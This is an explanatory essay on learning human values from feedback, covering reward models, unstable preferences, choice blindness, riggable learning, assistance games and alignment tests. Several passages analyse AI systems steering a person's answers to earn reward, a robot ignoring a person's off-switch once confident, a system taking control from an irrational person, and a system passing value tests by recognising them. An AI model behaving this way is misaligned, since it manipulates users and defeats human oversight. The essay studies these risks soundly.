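Ye and Benton found that the method of choosing stories to send to the expert did not affect how well the reward model agreed with the expert. From a pool of about 100 stories, they selected some at random, some on which the reward model's repeated grades varied most, and some on which it disagreed most with the expert. Agreement varied more between two rubrics written from the same stories than between the averages for the selection methods. These results seem to conflict with those of Asghari and colleagues, who selected thousands of questions and trained the reward model on all the answers. Ye and Benton tested selection only for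 rubrics and example critiques in the reward model's instructions, which use five to ten stories at a time. With so few examples, the wording of the rubric probably matters more than the choice of stories.

The study also provides some of the best evidence for collecting fresh answers. Ye and Benton trained a new writer from scratch with each of the reward models from three successive rounds. All three reward models matched the expert's judgments about equally well on stories by the untrained writer. The first had learned only from such stories, while the second and third had also learned from stories by a partly trained writer, and only those two recovered the full gain. A test on early stories would therefore not have shown which reward models were safe to optimise against.

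Fresh answers helped less when the reward model couldn't make good use of them. With rubrics, the writer's scores hardly improved after the first update, and new rubrics never brought the reward model's agreement with the expert back to its starting level. Ye and Benton suggest that once the writer has optimised against a reward model, that model's judgement is hard to correct with new instructions.

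Most of the expert's work on rubrics went into checking. Writing a rubric took only ten critiques, but choosing the best of 20 rubrics took 800 graded stories, and the expert graded another 100 stories after every 50 training steps to see whether quality was falling. Skipping these checks would be risky, because Ye and Benton found over-optimisation difficult to reverse. A person who wants to use a reward model safely therefore has to keep judging its results, even in rounds when her answers teach it nothing new.

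## When a person's answers are not what they value

A poster can be good simply because the client likes it, whereas a crowd worker who judges whether a face looks natural can be wrong. But we can often treat the same answer as either a definition of what is good or evidence of it. If the client's choice defines which poster is good, a program has succeeded once she says yes. The program can get a yes and still fail if her choice is evidence of something else, such as what she would pick if she had more time or knew more.

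### Four hard cases

Suppose the client likes a poster on Monday and hates it on Tuesday. Such changes seem to be common. *How Stable Are Human Aesthetic Preferences Across the Lifespan?* reports that people of all ages were rather inconsistent in what they liked over two weeks, though much more consistent than chance. On the definition reading, the client was right both times and $f$ changed overnight, so someone has to decide which day's answer to use. On the evidence reading, both answers are imperfect evidence of a longer-lasting taste, and the program should combine them.

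Averages over many people look far more stable than one person's answers. In *Scaling preferences using probabilistic choice models*, people rated 20 paintings before and after a round of comparisons, and the paintings' average ratings correlated at 0.92. This is weak evidence that any one person's ratings are stable, because individual changes mostly cancel out in an average. Average liking still rose from −0.32 to 0.56, possibly because people come to like what they have already seen. Being asked about a painting may therefore change how a person rates it later.

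A forged painting is a harder case, because the client may value it much less once she learns it is forged, although nothing she can see has changed. In *Individualism and the Extended-Self*, American participants valued an original painting at 75.8 on a percentage scale and an identical duplicate at 38.5. The gap was smaller for Indian participants (69.9 against 57.0). In *Revealing Rembrandt*, viewers showed no sign that they could tell real pictures from fakes, but advice about which were authentic still changed their brain activity.

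On the definition reading, a painting she believes to be real and a painting she knows to be fake are two different candidates, and her answer about each is right. A program could then do equally well by keeping the forgery secret, which seems clearly wrong. On the evidence reading, her earlier answer rested on a false belief and the later one corrects it. But the later answer may not be better in every respect. *Seeing a Work of Art Indirectly* describes the philosopher Currie's thesis that two paintings differ aesthetically only if people can perceive a difference between them. Currie sets forgery aside, but anyone who extended his thesis to it would say that the client had been right about the painting's beauty, and that her new answer is about something else, such as its history.

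The same doubt arises with pictures made by AI. In *Where does the bias begin?*, people gave artworks labelled as AI-generated an average liking rating of 5.03, compared with 5.29 for artworks labelled as human-made. The title describes this difference as a bias, but someone who cares who made a picture would consider it a preference.

Suppose a chatbot user asks what is wrong with her business plan. One reply calls the plan brilliant, the other points out that the costs don't add up, and she prefers the first. By the definition reading, the first reply is better. But she asked for the plan's faults and would presumably disown her choice if she lost her savings, so the evidence reading fits better. However, a nervous speaker who asks about her speech a minute before going on stage may really want encouragement, and her choice of the flattering reply would look the same in the data.

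Finally, the wording of a question can reverse the answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites the classic finding that people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate, though the two are the same fact. People also sometimes choose A over B but rate B higher. The definition reading would give one outcome two values. The evidence reading implies that at least one of the answers is mistaken, but neither wording is obviously the neutral one.

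Treating a person's answers as the definition of what they value therefore works best for momentary choices, such as which picture to look at now. For other choices, we need to know which answers are errors, and we may not be able to tell from the answers alone.

### Why behaviour can't separate preference from error

Suppose the chatbot user picks the flattering reply 73% of the time. We can add a term $b$ to the Bradley–Terry model for the pull of flattery, so that she picks flattering reply $x$ over honest reply $y$ with probability

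$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(f(x) - f(y) + b)}}.$$

Two quite different people fit her answers:

| $f(x) - f(y)$ | Pull of flattery $b$ | Chance of picking the flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 73% |
| −1 | 2 | 73% |

The top line describes someone who values flattery and acts accordingly, and the bottom line someone who values honesty more but finds flattery hard to resist. Asking her repeatedly would measure the random noise in her answers, but it would not distinguish a consistent pull toward flattery from a preference for it.

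Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that much better data wouldn't solve the problem. Their argument goes as follows:

1. A person has a reward function $R$, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner $p$, which turns $R$ into behaviour. All her biases are in the planner.
2. An observer knows her policy $\pi$, which is what she would do in every possible situation. This is more than anyone could learn from questions.
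3. The observer can reject a pair $(p, R)$ only if it predicts different behaviour, so that $p(R) \ne \pi$.
4. For every reward function, some planner predicts the right behaviour. One such planner ignores $R$ and always outputs $\pi$. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward function at all.
5. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't help, because some of the simplest pairs are absurd, and every sensible pair has an opposite that is about equally simple.

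The last step is surprising because a preference for simplicity usually solves this kind of problem in learning. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the pair. Applying $p$ to $R$ gives $\pi$, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than $\pi$ itself. Three absurd pairs are almost as simple as $\pi$. In one, the person wants nothing and her planner produces what she does. In another, she wants exactly what she does. In the third, she wants the opposite of everything she does and always picks the worst action.

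Changing two signs turns a sensible pair $(p, R)$ into its opposite. Let $-p$ be the planner given by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then $(-p)(-R) = p(R)$, so the pair $(-p, -R)$ predicts the same behaviour as $(p, R)$ and takes hardly any more code. We therefore can't use simplicity to tell whether a person is fairly good at getting what she wants or fairly good at avoiding it.

The results assume a reasonable programming language, because a contrived one could give any chosen pair a very short description. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones, because it needs so much detail. For example, irrelevant numbers can change how much people will pay for something, and the sensible pair would have to specify why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The problem of the opposite pair remains even if the conjecture is false.

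We could ask the person whether her choice was a mistake, but her reply is just more behaviour, and it can change. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky in which people judged which choice in a puzzle was rational, and some reversed their judgement after hearing an argument for the other side.

Knowing how a person thinks might help more. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. Her call is consistent with two opposite goals. She may want to win the money and have worked out that Bob is unlikely to have those cards. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and take his confidence as a sign that he has them. If we could see her calculating the odds from the cards, we would conclude that she wants the money.

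To do this, we would have to know which part of her thinking is the calculation of odds. *Learning human preferences*, an essay that builds on the paper, argues that simplicity is a good guide for inferring the algorithm behind a person's behaviour, but not for deciding which parts of that algorithm to label "belief" or "preference". A commenter on the essay replies that these labels are useful for prediction. For example, a hockey match is easier to describe if you separate what each team wants from how it plays, because the teams switch ends after the first period. The same separation might therefore be useful to an AI system. This is a good reason to expect a system to represent goals in some form, but it doesn't rule out the opposite pair, which predicts the effect of the switch equally well.

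### Assumptions about error

People constantly judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions that don't come from observation, which they call normative assumptions. The response models in earlier sections also make a normative assumption. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the client picks the better poster more than half the time, which rules out a client who tends to choose what she dislikes. But under this assumption, the model also counts every consistent error as a preference, including errors caused by flattery.

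We can use weaker assumptions. The essay suggests that preferences change much more slowly than beliefs, so a sudden reversal after new information probably reflects a change of belief. We could also assume that two wordings with the same meaning should get the same answer. If option A leads by 1 with one wording and trails by 1 with the other, the change in wording shifted A's lead by 2. However, this doesn't show which wording is distorting the answer. A's true lead could be 1, −1 or anything in between, and taking the average would require another assumption.

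*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) shows how much can be learned about a person's preferences with a few well-chosen assumptions. It studies inverse decision theory, which infers what a person cares about from yes/no decisions she makes without knowing all the facts. The main example is an emergency room doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let $c$ be the loss from treating someone needlessly and $1-c$ the loss from missing a heart attack. If the probability of a heart attack is $q$, the expected loss is $(1-q)c$ from treating and $q(1-c)$ from not treating, so treating is at least as good when $q \ge c$.

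If the doctor treats patients whose risk is 20% or more, we can infer that $c = 0.2$, so she considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as needless treatment. Obvious cases would not have revealed this, because every doctor treats a patient who is certainly having a heart attack. Uncertainty about the facts helps here. The doctor can be unsure whether a patient is having a heart attack and still be quite sure how bad each mistake would be, whereas a client who can't choose between two shades of blue is unsure of their own preference.

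To find $c$ to within $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$, it is enough to observe

$$m = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\varepsilon}$$

decisions, where $p_c$ is roughly the density of cases close to the doctor's threshold. If risks are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, 74 decisions determine $c$ to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, it takes 738. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can improve on this formula by more than a constant factor. If every case is obvious, no number of decisions is enough.

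The method can also handle a doctor who decides badly. Suppose she ignores heart traces and looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. She sends home a patient whose risk is 90% given all the evidence, but only 15% given the two signs she checks. If we assume that she used all the evidence, we will conclude that $c$ is above 0.9, meaning that she considers needless treatment more than nine times as bad as a missed heart attack, but if we know what she looked at, we will conclude only that $c$ is above 0.15. When the observer knows which evidence the doctor uses, the formula for $m$ still holds with a suitably adjusted $q$. An observer who doesn't know can still learn $c$ under a further technical condition, but the number of decisions needed grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the error takes about four times as many decisions.

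These results depend on several conditions:

- The observer knows how likely each diagnosis is, given the evidence.
- The doctor always considers a right decision better than a wrong one.
- Among the decision rules she considers, she uses the one with the lowest expected loss.
- Raising $c$ can only make her treat fewer patients, never swap some patients for others.
- Some of her cases fall close to her threshold.

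The condition that right decisions are better excludes Armstrong and Mindermann's opposite pair, which here would be a doctor who wants to make mistakes. The result is therefore consistent with theirs, and it shows which assumptions are enough in one setting. It also depends on the condition that the doctor's decisions have the lowest expected loss. Laidlaw and Russell show that if we assume only that the decisions are nearly as good as the best possible, even unlimited data can't determine $c$ exactly. They acknowledge that observers rarely know the probabilities and that real people may not minimise expected loss.

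The method would be hard to apply to posters. Whether a patient has a heart attack is a fact separate from the doctor's judgment, but there may be no such fact for a client judging a poster to get right.

### Preferences made on the spot

All of these replies assume that the person already has a preference to discover. Many psychologists think that people often construct a preference when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues trace this view to work by Paul Slovic and others.

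In experiments on choice blindness, researchers secretly swap what a person has chosen. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the original experiment, in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice while holding the photograph. In 3 of 15 trials, the researchers used a card trick to hand them the photograph of the face they had rejected. Participants did not notice 87% of the swaps at the time, and some justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had.

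*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) repeated this with the kind of comparison used to train reward models. Fifty people chose between pairs of chatbot replies and then explained each choice. For four of each person's choices, the explanation page showed the rejected reply as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to report 91% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people reported none. One participant chose a reply explaining that Lucifer is called the morning star because of the planet Venus. The page then showed the rejected reply, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

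This doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong. The swap came after the choice, when participants could no longer see the replies side by side. Some may have noticed but said nothing, since nine people later described the manipulation although they had not objected to any swap. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* also presents evidence, partly from people's pupils, that people can detect a swap without reporting it. And many pairs were probably close, because participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. But a person can give a detailed, sincere reason for a choice she never made, so a good explanation is weak evidence that she had a settled preference.

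The swap can also change what people like. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, report earlier findings that people's liking for the swapped-in option rises within seconds. In studies of how choosing affects liking, a choice also reveals what the person already preferred, and *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* shows that this alone can make liking for the chosen option appear to rise. But in a swap, the person had rejected the option, so this flaw should make their liking for it appear to fall, which makes the rise harder to dismiss as an artifact.

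If preferences are constructed, a person's $f$ may depend on the question as well as on the candidate. Suppose the client picks the red poster over the blue one in 75% of settings and wordings. The Bradley–Terry model treats this as a gap of 1.1 in $f$. Ghafouri and colleagues accept such an estimate when the variation comes from weighing different legitimate considerations. They distinguish this from cases where she has no preference or is responding to something irrelevant, such as which poster came first, though these can produce the same percentage. Even in the legitimate case, $f$ is an average over settings and wordings, so it depends on which ones the program uses. If the program always uses the same wording, a thousand answers will give a precise estimate only of how she responds to that wording.

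Ghafouri and colleagues suggest checking whether answers stay the same over time and across equivalent wordings, whether they predict what people do, and whether they fit with related attitudes. In data on harmful prompts, removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Removing raters at random would also have changed some close majorities, so inconsistency doesn't account for the whole figure. Consistency also doesn't show that raters are answering the same question. One rater may always take "helpful" to mean informative while another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and both will pass a repeat test.

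A fixed $f$ can still be useful. Ghafouri and colleagues expect preferences to be stable when one reply is clearly better than another, and people's taste in pictures stays consistent more often than chance would predict. A fixed $f$ is probably a good approximation for large differences but a poor one for close or unfamiliar choices, which are often the ones a program asks about.

### How questions can steer answers

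*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if people form preferences through interaction, then a system that learns from people helps to produce the signal it optimises. The program chooses the wording and order of the questions and the candidates it shows, and any of these can affect the answer. Showing the client a poster repeatedly may make her like it more. A person's later behaviour doesn't reveal that she was influenced. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they really like the product.

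*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) explains when a system can push its own learning in a chosen direction. In its example, a child learns whether to become a banker or a doctor by asking one parent, whose answer settles the question. It is easier to do well as a banker, so becoming a banker is worth 10 if that is the child's goal, while becoming a doctor is worth only 1 if that is her goal. If the child knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor", she can choose her goal by choosing whom to ask.

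A learning process is unriggable if no way of acting changes what the system expects to conclude on average. Let $h$ be a complete record of actions and answers, and let $e(h)$ be the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by how probable the learning process makes each one after $h$. Then the sum

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\, e(h)$$

must be the same for every policy $\pi$ the system could follow, and this must remain true from every later point in the process.

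Armstrong and colleagues also define a stronger condition: a process is uninfluenceable if some fact about the world determines the reward function and answers only provide evidence about that fact. If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals what they both think, so the process is uninfluenceable. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other parent, the chance of "banker" is 50% whichever parent the child asks. The process is then unriggable, but her choice of parent still determines her goal whenever the parents disagree.

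This weaker condition allows manipulation. Suppose a coin toss determines whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, the program can flip a switch so that it gets the reward if the other side wins instead. The chance that the reward will be for a white win is 50% whether or not it flips the switch, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the program flips the switch.

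### Seeking information and seeking a good score

A program that chooses questions only to learn about a fixed $f$ has no reason to steer the person's answers. Suppose the client is equally likely to want a photograph or a drawing, and a leading question would make her say "drawing" 90% of the time whatever she wants. If the program's model accounts for this, the information gain from her answer is zero, so a neutral question is the better choice. More generally, Bayes' rule guarantees that the program's average belief after a question equals its belief before, so no question can, on average, raise the probability it assigns to her wanting a drawing.

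This protection works only if the program has the right response model and its goal is to learn the preference she had before the question. With the wrong response model, it will treat her answer to the leading question as real evidence. If it is rewarded instead for predicting her future answers, it could do well by making her tastes more predictable.

Now suppose the program earns a reward for the final poster. It can make an excellent drawing, which earns 10 if the client wants a drawing, but only a poor photograph, which earns 1 if she wants a photograph. The wrong kind of poster earns nothing. For simplicity, assume she answers the neutral question without error. The table shows the program's expected reward under each reading of her answer.

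| Question | Her answer defines what she wants | Her answer is evidence of what she wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Leading | 9.1 | 5.0 |

On the definition reading, the leading question is much better for the program because it produces a client who is easy to please. On the evidence reading, the neutral question is better, because the program learns nothing from the leading one and has to guess what to draw. A reward for good outcomes therefore gives the program a reason to steer the client only when the program judges the outcome by a preference that its own questions can change.

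Armstrong and colleagues observed this in a small simulation of the career example. A robot could walk to a pile of money (the banker's reward, 10) or a stethoscope (the doctor's reward, 1), and it could visit either parent along the way. Each step reduced its reward by 0.1. The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct.

- When the robot knew that its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor", it walked to its mother for an answer it could already predict and then went back for the money. It scored 9.5, whereas going straight to the money would have scored 9.9.
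- When it knew that both parents would say "doctor", it avoided them and took the money. It expected 4.9 because it still counted as undecided, but its true score was −0.1, and 0.9 was available.
- When it didn't know what either parent would say, it asked its father because he was closer. It expected 5.2, but by the mother's standard it averaged only 2.45, against 5.0 for a robot that asked her.

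Their remedy is to define the goal by what would have happened without the system's influence. Suppose we tell a system to maximise whatever reward function someone writes in an envelope an hour from now. The system could put its own function in the envelope. If we instead specify the function the person would have written if we had never switched the system on, tampering with the envelope gains it nothing. For the client, the target could be the answer she would have given to a neutral question fixed in advance.

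Someone still has to choose that question, as the researchers chose the mother's answer over the father's, and that choice is another normative assumption. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To make it unriggable, people have to settle a great deal beforehand, perhaps before anyone knows which mistakes to expect.

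The evidence reading also has a danger. If the client's choices often fall short of what she values, a system that knows her values could do better by choosing for her. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from her. They note that their model doesn't yet capture self-determination. If a client wants to choose her own poster, even if she chooses badly, $f$ would have to include that wish.

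## What this means for teaching an AI system human values

Anyone who wants an AI system to act on human values has the poster problem on a much larger scale. The system can change far more than ten sliders, and nobody has a formula for how good the results are. The argument from scarcity concludes that asking people isn't enough:

1. We can observe what people value only through their judgements.
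2. People can give few answers, and each answer carries little information.
3. Without assumptions about what people value, the number of answers needed grows with the number of possible outcomes.
4. Queries alone therefore can't give a powerful optimiser a full account of human values.

Suppose 30 yes/no features describe an outcome, such as whether a policy closes a hospital or raises a tax. There are then $2^{30}$ possible outcomes, or about 1.07 billion. If a person could rank them in any order, finding the one she likes best takes almost as many comparisons. Someone who answered one question a minute, eight hours a day, 250 days a year for 40 years would give 4.8 million answers, and finding the best outcome would take more than 220 times that many.

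The argument is about powerful optimisers because they will probably find options that a rough estimate of $f$ overrates, like the garish posters. A weak optimiser chooses among a few familiar options, where a rough estimate is good enough.

### Behaviour and text as evidence

The first premise is too strong if "judgements" means answers to a program's questions. People also give evidence of their values when they buy things, vote, quarrel, apologise, and write laws and novels. There is far more of this evidence than anyone could collect by asking, and most of it already exists.

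But more evidence of this kind doesn't settle how to interpret it. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that every possible reward function fits a person's behaviour, even when that behaviour is completely known. Text helps because people write about which choices they regret and why, but a program still needs a way to judge when those accounts are reliable.

An instruction such as "do what the people who wrote this value" points the system to data instead of describing human values, but it only looks short, according to a comment on the online essay *What is ambitious value learning?*. Someone has to specify what counts as the person, what to do when she contradicts herself, and how to interpret any data from inside her brain. A mistake in any of these could lead a powerful optimiser to the wrong result, just as a mistake in a hand-written objective could.

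*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2025) makes a more general objection. Following David Hume, it argues that facts about what people do never logically entail what anyone ought to do. This seems right, but it applies equally to people's answers to questions, and learning doesn't normally require entailment. The objection therefore shows that value learning needs normative assumptions, as the response models do, not that evidence is scarce. The paper also cites Isaiah Berlin's view that people have many values, which can't be reduced to one or measured on one scale. If Berlin is right, this is a bigger problem, because there may be no single $f$ to find, however many answers people give.

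### Richer answers and more people

The second premise is about right for comparisons but too pessimistic about language, since one sentence can rule out many outcomes at once. If someone could state 30 rules that each halved the remaining outcomes, she would identify the best of a billion outcomes in a few minutes.

People often can't state the right rules before they have seen the options. Rules also have exceptions. People have to state each one separately, and they may not think of it until a case comes up. For example, someone may tell a system never to lie to her and realise only later that she doesn't mind lies about a surprise party.

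Asking more people also helps less than one might expect, because each extra yes/no feature doubles the number of outcomes. One person's 4.8 million answers would be enough to find the best outcome when there are 22 features. If all eight billion people on Earth had exactly the same values and answered full time for 40 years, their answers would be enough for 55 features.

People's values also differ. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) claim that this creates a trilemma for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method of training language models on people's judgements. According to them, no RLHF system can do all of the following:

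- represent diverse human values to within a small error
- keep its need for data and computing from growing faster than a polynomial
- remain reliable under hostile inputs and changed conditions

Asking more people would provide more data but also add more values to represent. This general result suggests that we shouldn't treat a million people's answers as a million answers about one function, though it doesn't show how badly any particular system will do.

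### Structure from pretrained models

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which holds only "without assumptions". If values were linear in the 30 features, for example, a program would have to learn only 30 weights. The practical question is where to get assumptions like this for human values in general.

A language model pretrained on a huge amount of human writing has presumably learned which situations people call cruel, fair or embarrassing, so a few answers from someone might be enough to find out how much each of these matters to them. The 2026 results with thousands of critiques or choices all started from pretrained models, so those counts don't include what the models had already learned from text. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, suggests that a model trained mostly on human data may start with beliefs close to people's, at least on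 average.

As with the poster estimates, being right on average isn't enough if the model will guide a powerful search. If it correctly predicted people's answers about 10,000 random outcomes, we could be 95% confident only that it was wrong about fewer than roughly 3 in 10,000. Among a billion outcomes, that allows about 320,000 errors.

Asking people new questions about options near the current best would reveal errors that the present search can reach, but a stronger search may later reach others. People can also miss mistakes that they share with the model. If a model has learned a prejudice from human writing, a person with the same prejudice will approve of its judgements.

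Pretrained models therefore weaken the third premise considerably, because a system built on one doesn't have to learn everything from answers. But we can't be sure how much they weaken it, because the cases that are hardest to check are also the ones that matter most in optimisation.

### Ambitious and narrow value learning

The argument's conclusion matters only if a system needs a full account of human values. Ambitious value learning needs one. *What is ambitious value learning?* defines it as learning, from human behaviour, an explicit utility function that captures what people care about. A system that maximised this function could make the world better for people than they could themselves. Imitation is a less ambitious goal, because a perfect imitator does only as well as the person it copies.

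The essay is only about whether such a function could be defined in principle, so it assumes unlimited computing power and data. The data may even include what a person would do if placed in any simulated environment with false memories of her life so far. The essay also leaves out practical problems, such as a system that acts before it has learned enough.

Even with these assumptions, the comments on the essay raise serious doubts. Someone with different experiences may become a person with different values, so the data from all these simulated lives might not fit one function. A reader suggests that the system first learn how people want to live while they work out their values, and then learn only from lives of that kind. The essay's author replies that this assumes people can't be mistaken about how they want to live, and the reader admits to being almost certainly mistaken about it.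 People's goals may also depend on which moral arguments they happen to hear first. The essay's author considers ambitious value learning difficult and probably the wrong aim.

Narrow value learning aims to learn only what someone wants in a particular task, such as choosing a poster or comparing transplant policies. With ten yes/no features instead of 30, there are 1,024 possible outcomes instead of about a billion. For transplants, about 40 answers were enough to predict most of a participant's other choices.

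However, a narrow utility is a good guide only while the system can't affect much outside the task. A policy that only allocates hearts can improve one-year survival on the waiting list by saving people. A system with more options could also improve it by discouraging hospitals from listing their sickest patients. The participants never said this would be wrong, because no one asked them about it. Narrow value learning is therefore a reasonable way around scarcity for systems with narrow options, but less so for a general-purpose agent.

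### Systems that stay uncertain and keep asking

A system can also learn a person's preferences as it works. In an assistance game, a person and a robot work together for the same reward, the person's utility, which the robot doesn't know at the start. Nayebi describes the best-known version, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016. The robot gains nothing by satisfying a wrong guess about what the person wants, so it has a reason to watch her, ask her and accept corrections.

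The off-switch game is a special case that shows when this works. Suppose a robot can take an action worth 10 if the person wants it and −10 if they don't. Doing nothing is worth 0. The robot can act at once or first let the person decide whether to switch it off. The table shows the expected value of each choice.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Ask a person who never errs | Ask a person who errs 10% of the time |
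|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| 95% | 9.0 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

When the robot is 70% confident, it does better to ask, even if the person sometimes makes mistakes. At 95%, it does better to ignore a person who errs 10% of the time. In this example, asking is better than acting immediately exactly when the robot is more likely to be wrong than the person. The robot defers because it is uncertain, so it stops deferring once it is confident enough.

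This is sensible if the robot's confidence is justified. But the robot can become very confident in a wrong utility, just as the program can when its client has a taste that isn't on its list. The robot would then ignore the person's objections when they matter most.

In an assistance game, the robot needs fewer answers because it has to ask only when the answer could change what it does. Most of the billion outcomes will never be among its options. Nobody knows in general how many questions that leaves, and Nayebi describes how much coordination CIRL requires as an open question. CIRL is also hard to apply when situations have many features. If a system made 10,000 decisions a day and asked about 1% of them, someone would have to answer 100 questions a day.

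*The Oversight Game* (2025) gives a condition under which a system can safely skip a question. Suppose the system's estimate of how well things will go never differs from the person's by more than $\delta$, whatever the two of them do. If the system rates acting above asking by more than $2\delta$, the person must prefer acting too, because the system can overrate acting by at most $\delta$ and underrate asking by at most $\delta$. With $\delta = 1$, for example, if the system rates acting 3 higher than asking, the person prefers acting by at least 1. Using this rule requires knowing $\delta$ for every situation, which takes much of the knowledge about the person's values that the system lacks.

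### Testing a system's values

Checking whether a system has the right values may also take fewer questions than teaching them. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) compares this to a driving test. An examiner only needs to know whether the driver is good enough, not everything the driver would do.

The paper calls a robot $\varepsilon$-aligned if, from every starting state, its behaviour comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible result by the person's own standard. The paper's exact tests require $\varepsilon = 0$. They also assume that the robot is rational, meaning it always takes an action that is best under its own reward function, and that its reward is a weighted sum of features that the person's reward also uses.

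In any state, the person considers some action $a$ best and another action $b$ worse. Let $\Phi_a$ be the total amount of each feature that she expects if the robot takes action $a$ and then continues in the best way, with later amounts counting for less, and let $\Phi_b$ be the same for $b$. The robot's weights $w'$ agree with her preference if

$$w' \cdot (\Phi_a - \Phi_b) > 0.$$

A robot is aligned if it satisfies this for every state and every such pair of actions. Most of these conditions follow from a few others, so the test needs to check only those few. The inequality must be strict because a robot that is indifferent to everything would satisfy a non-strict version, even though it might do anything.

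In one example, a robot crosses a small grid. It gains 50 points for reaching the green square, and loses 1 for each white square and 50 for each blue square, which is water. Two questions are enough to test any rational robot. The first is whether it prefers going straight to the green square over wandering across more white squares, and the second is whether it prefers white squares to water.

The number of questions depends on what the examiner can ask for:

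| What the robot reveals | Questions for $k$ features |
|---|---|
| Its weights | 1 |
| Its reward in a chosen state | At most $k$ |
| Its long-run value for a state or action | At most $k(d+1)$, where $d$ is the largest number of states that can follow an action |
| Which of two paths it prefers | 2 in the island example |
| Only its action in a chosen state | No number gives certainty |

With actions alone, certainty is impossible because the robot might act differently the next time it is in the same state.

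These counts apply only if the examiner can write down her own reward function. If she can't, a program first has to learn it by asking her questions. Brown and colleagues tried this in a driving simulation with a simulated person. The program asked up to 100 questions and turned the most useful ones into a test for robots. The best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them had only six questions. Asking the simulated person more than 50 questions improved accuracy very little. Making the six-question test took up to 100 answers, so it would save the most effort when many robots have to pass the same test.

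In a pilot study with real people's answers, the resulting test was 72% accurate. This is far too low for an important safety check, although the study was only a first attempt. People's answers were probably noisier than the simulated ones, and a weighted sum of the chosen features may not have fitted their preferences well.

Brown and colleagues also prove that two questions can be enough to test a rational robot across infinitely many environments with the same states and the same reward. But to answer each question, the robot must give its complete policy for a specially constructed environment. With a million states, each answer would list what the robot does in all of them. The examiner must also know the right reward function and be able to build any environment she likes. The theorem shows that checking can take fewer questions than learning, but it doesn't show that a person could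 check an AI system's values with two ordinary questions.

All tests that ask a robot about its preferences assume that it answers truthfully. A system that could recognise the test and predict the right answers would pass regardless of its values.

### Outcomes that people can't judge unaided

The client can judge a poster in a second, but nobody can judge a 1,000-page contract that quickly. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, use legal drafting as an example because a misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars. If experts had to read an entire contract to give a model one piece of feedback, training would be far too expensive. A quick opinion wouldn't help, since they would probably miss such a small error.

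In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI models compete to convince a human judge. The simplest protocol in the 2023 paper works as follows:

1. Model A completes the task and writes out every step.
2. Model B looks for a mistake and points to one step.
3. A person judges only that step. If it is correct, A wins, and otherwise B wins.

B can win only if A has made a mistake, by pointing to it, so the person judges just the step B points to, whether the work has 100 steps or a million. This protocol relies on cross-examination, questioning separate copies of a model to see whether their answers agree. In a version without cross-examination, A describes the situation halfway through the work, and B says which half contains the mistake. They keep dividing the chosen half this way until one step remains, which takes about 20 rounds for a million steps.

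Real judges don't always agree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also provide a protocol for noisy judgements. At each step that needs a human judgement, A estimates the probability that a person would say yes. The two models then turn this probability into an answer using a random number they generate jointly, which neither can control alone. B can stop the debate if it considers an estimate wrong.

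For example, suppose a researcher asks model A to review all studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. A leaves out one study and estimates that 75% of people would call the study's methods clearly flawed. If model B objects, human raters judge the methods. A wins if close to 75% of them call the methods clearly flawed, and otherwise B wins.

The protocol needs on the order of $K^2$ judgements, however long the work is. $K$ measures how sensitive the final result is to the judgements. If every judgement's probability changes by at most some small amount, the probability of the final result changes by at most $K$ times that amount. $K$ is about 1 for an average of many judgements, but it can be about 1,000 for a conclusion that needs all of 1,000 steps to hold, because small errors add up.

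This number can still be very large. For $K = 1$, the protocol's formula requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. Little effort probably went into keeping this constant small, and a few dozen raters could easily tell a claimed 75% from a true 40%. But the protocol also has to catch a model that makes many tiny false claims, which takes much greater precision. The honest side is then guaranteed to win only 60% of the time, and raising this to 95% would take a majority vote over about 65 debates.

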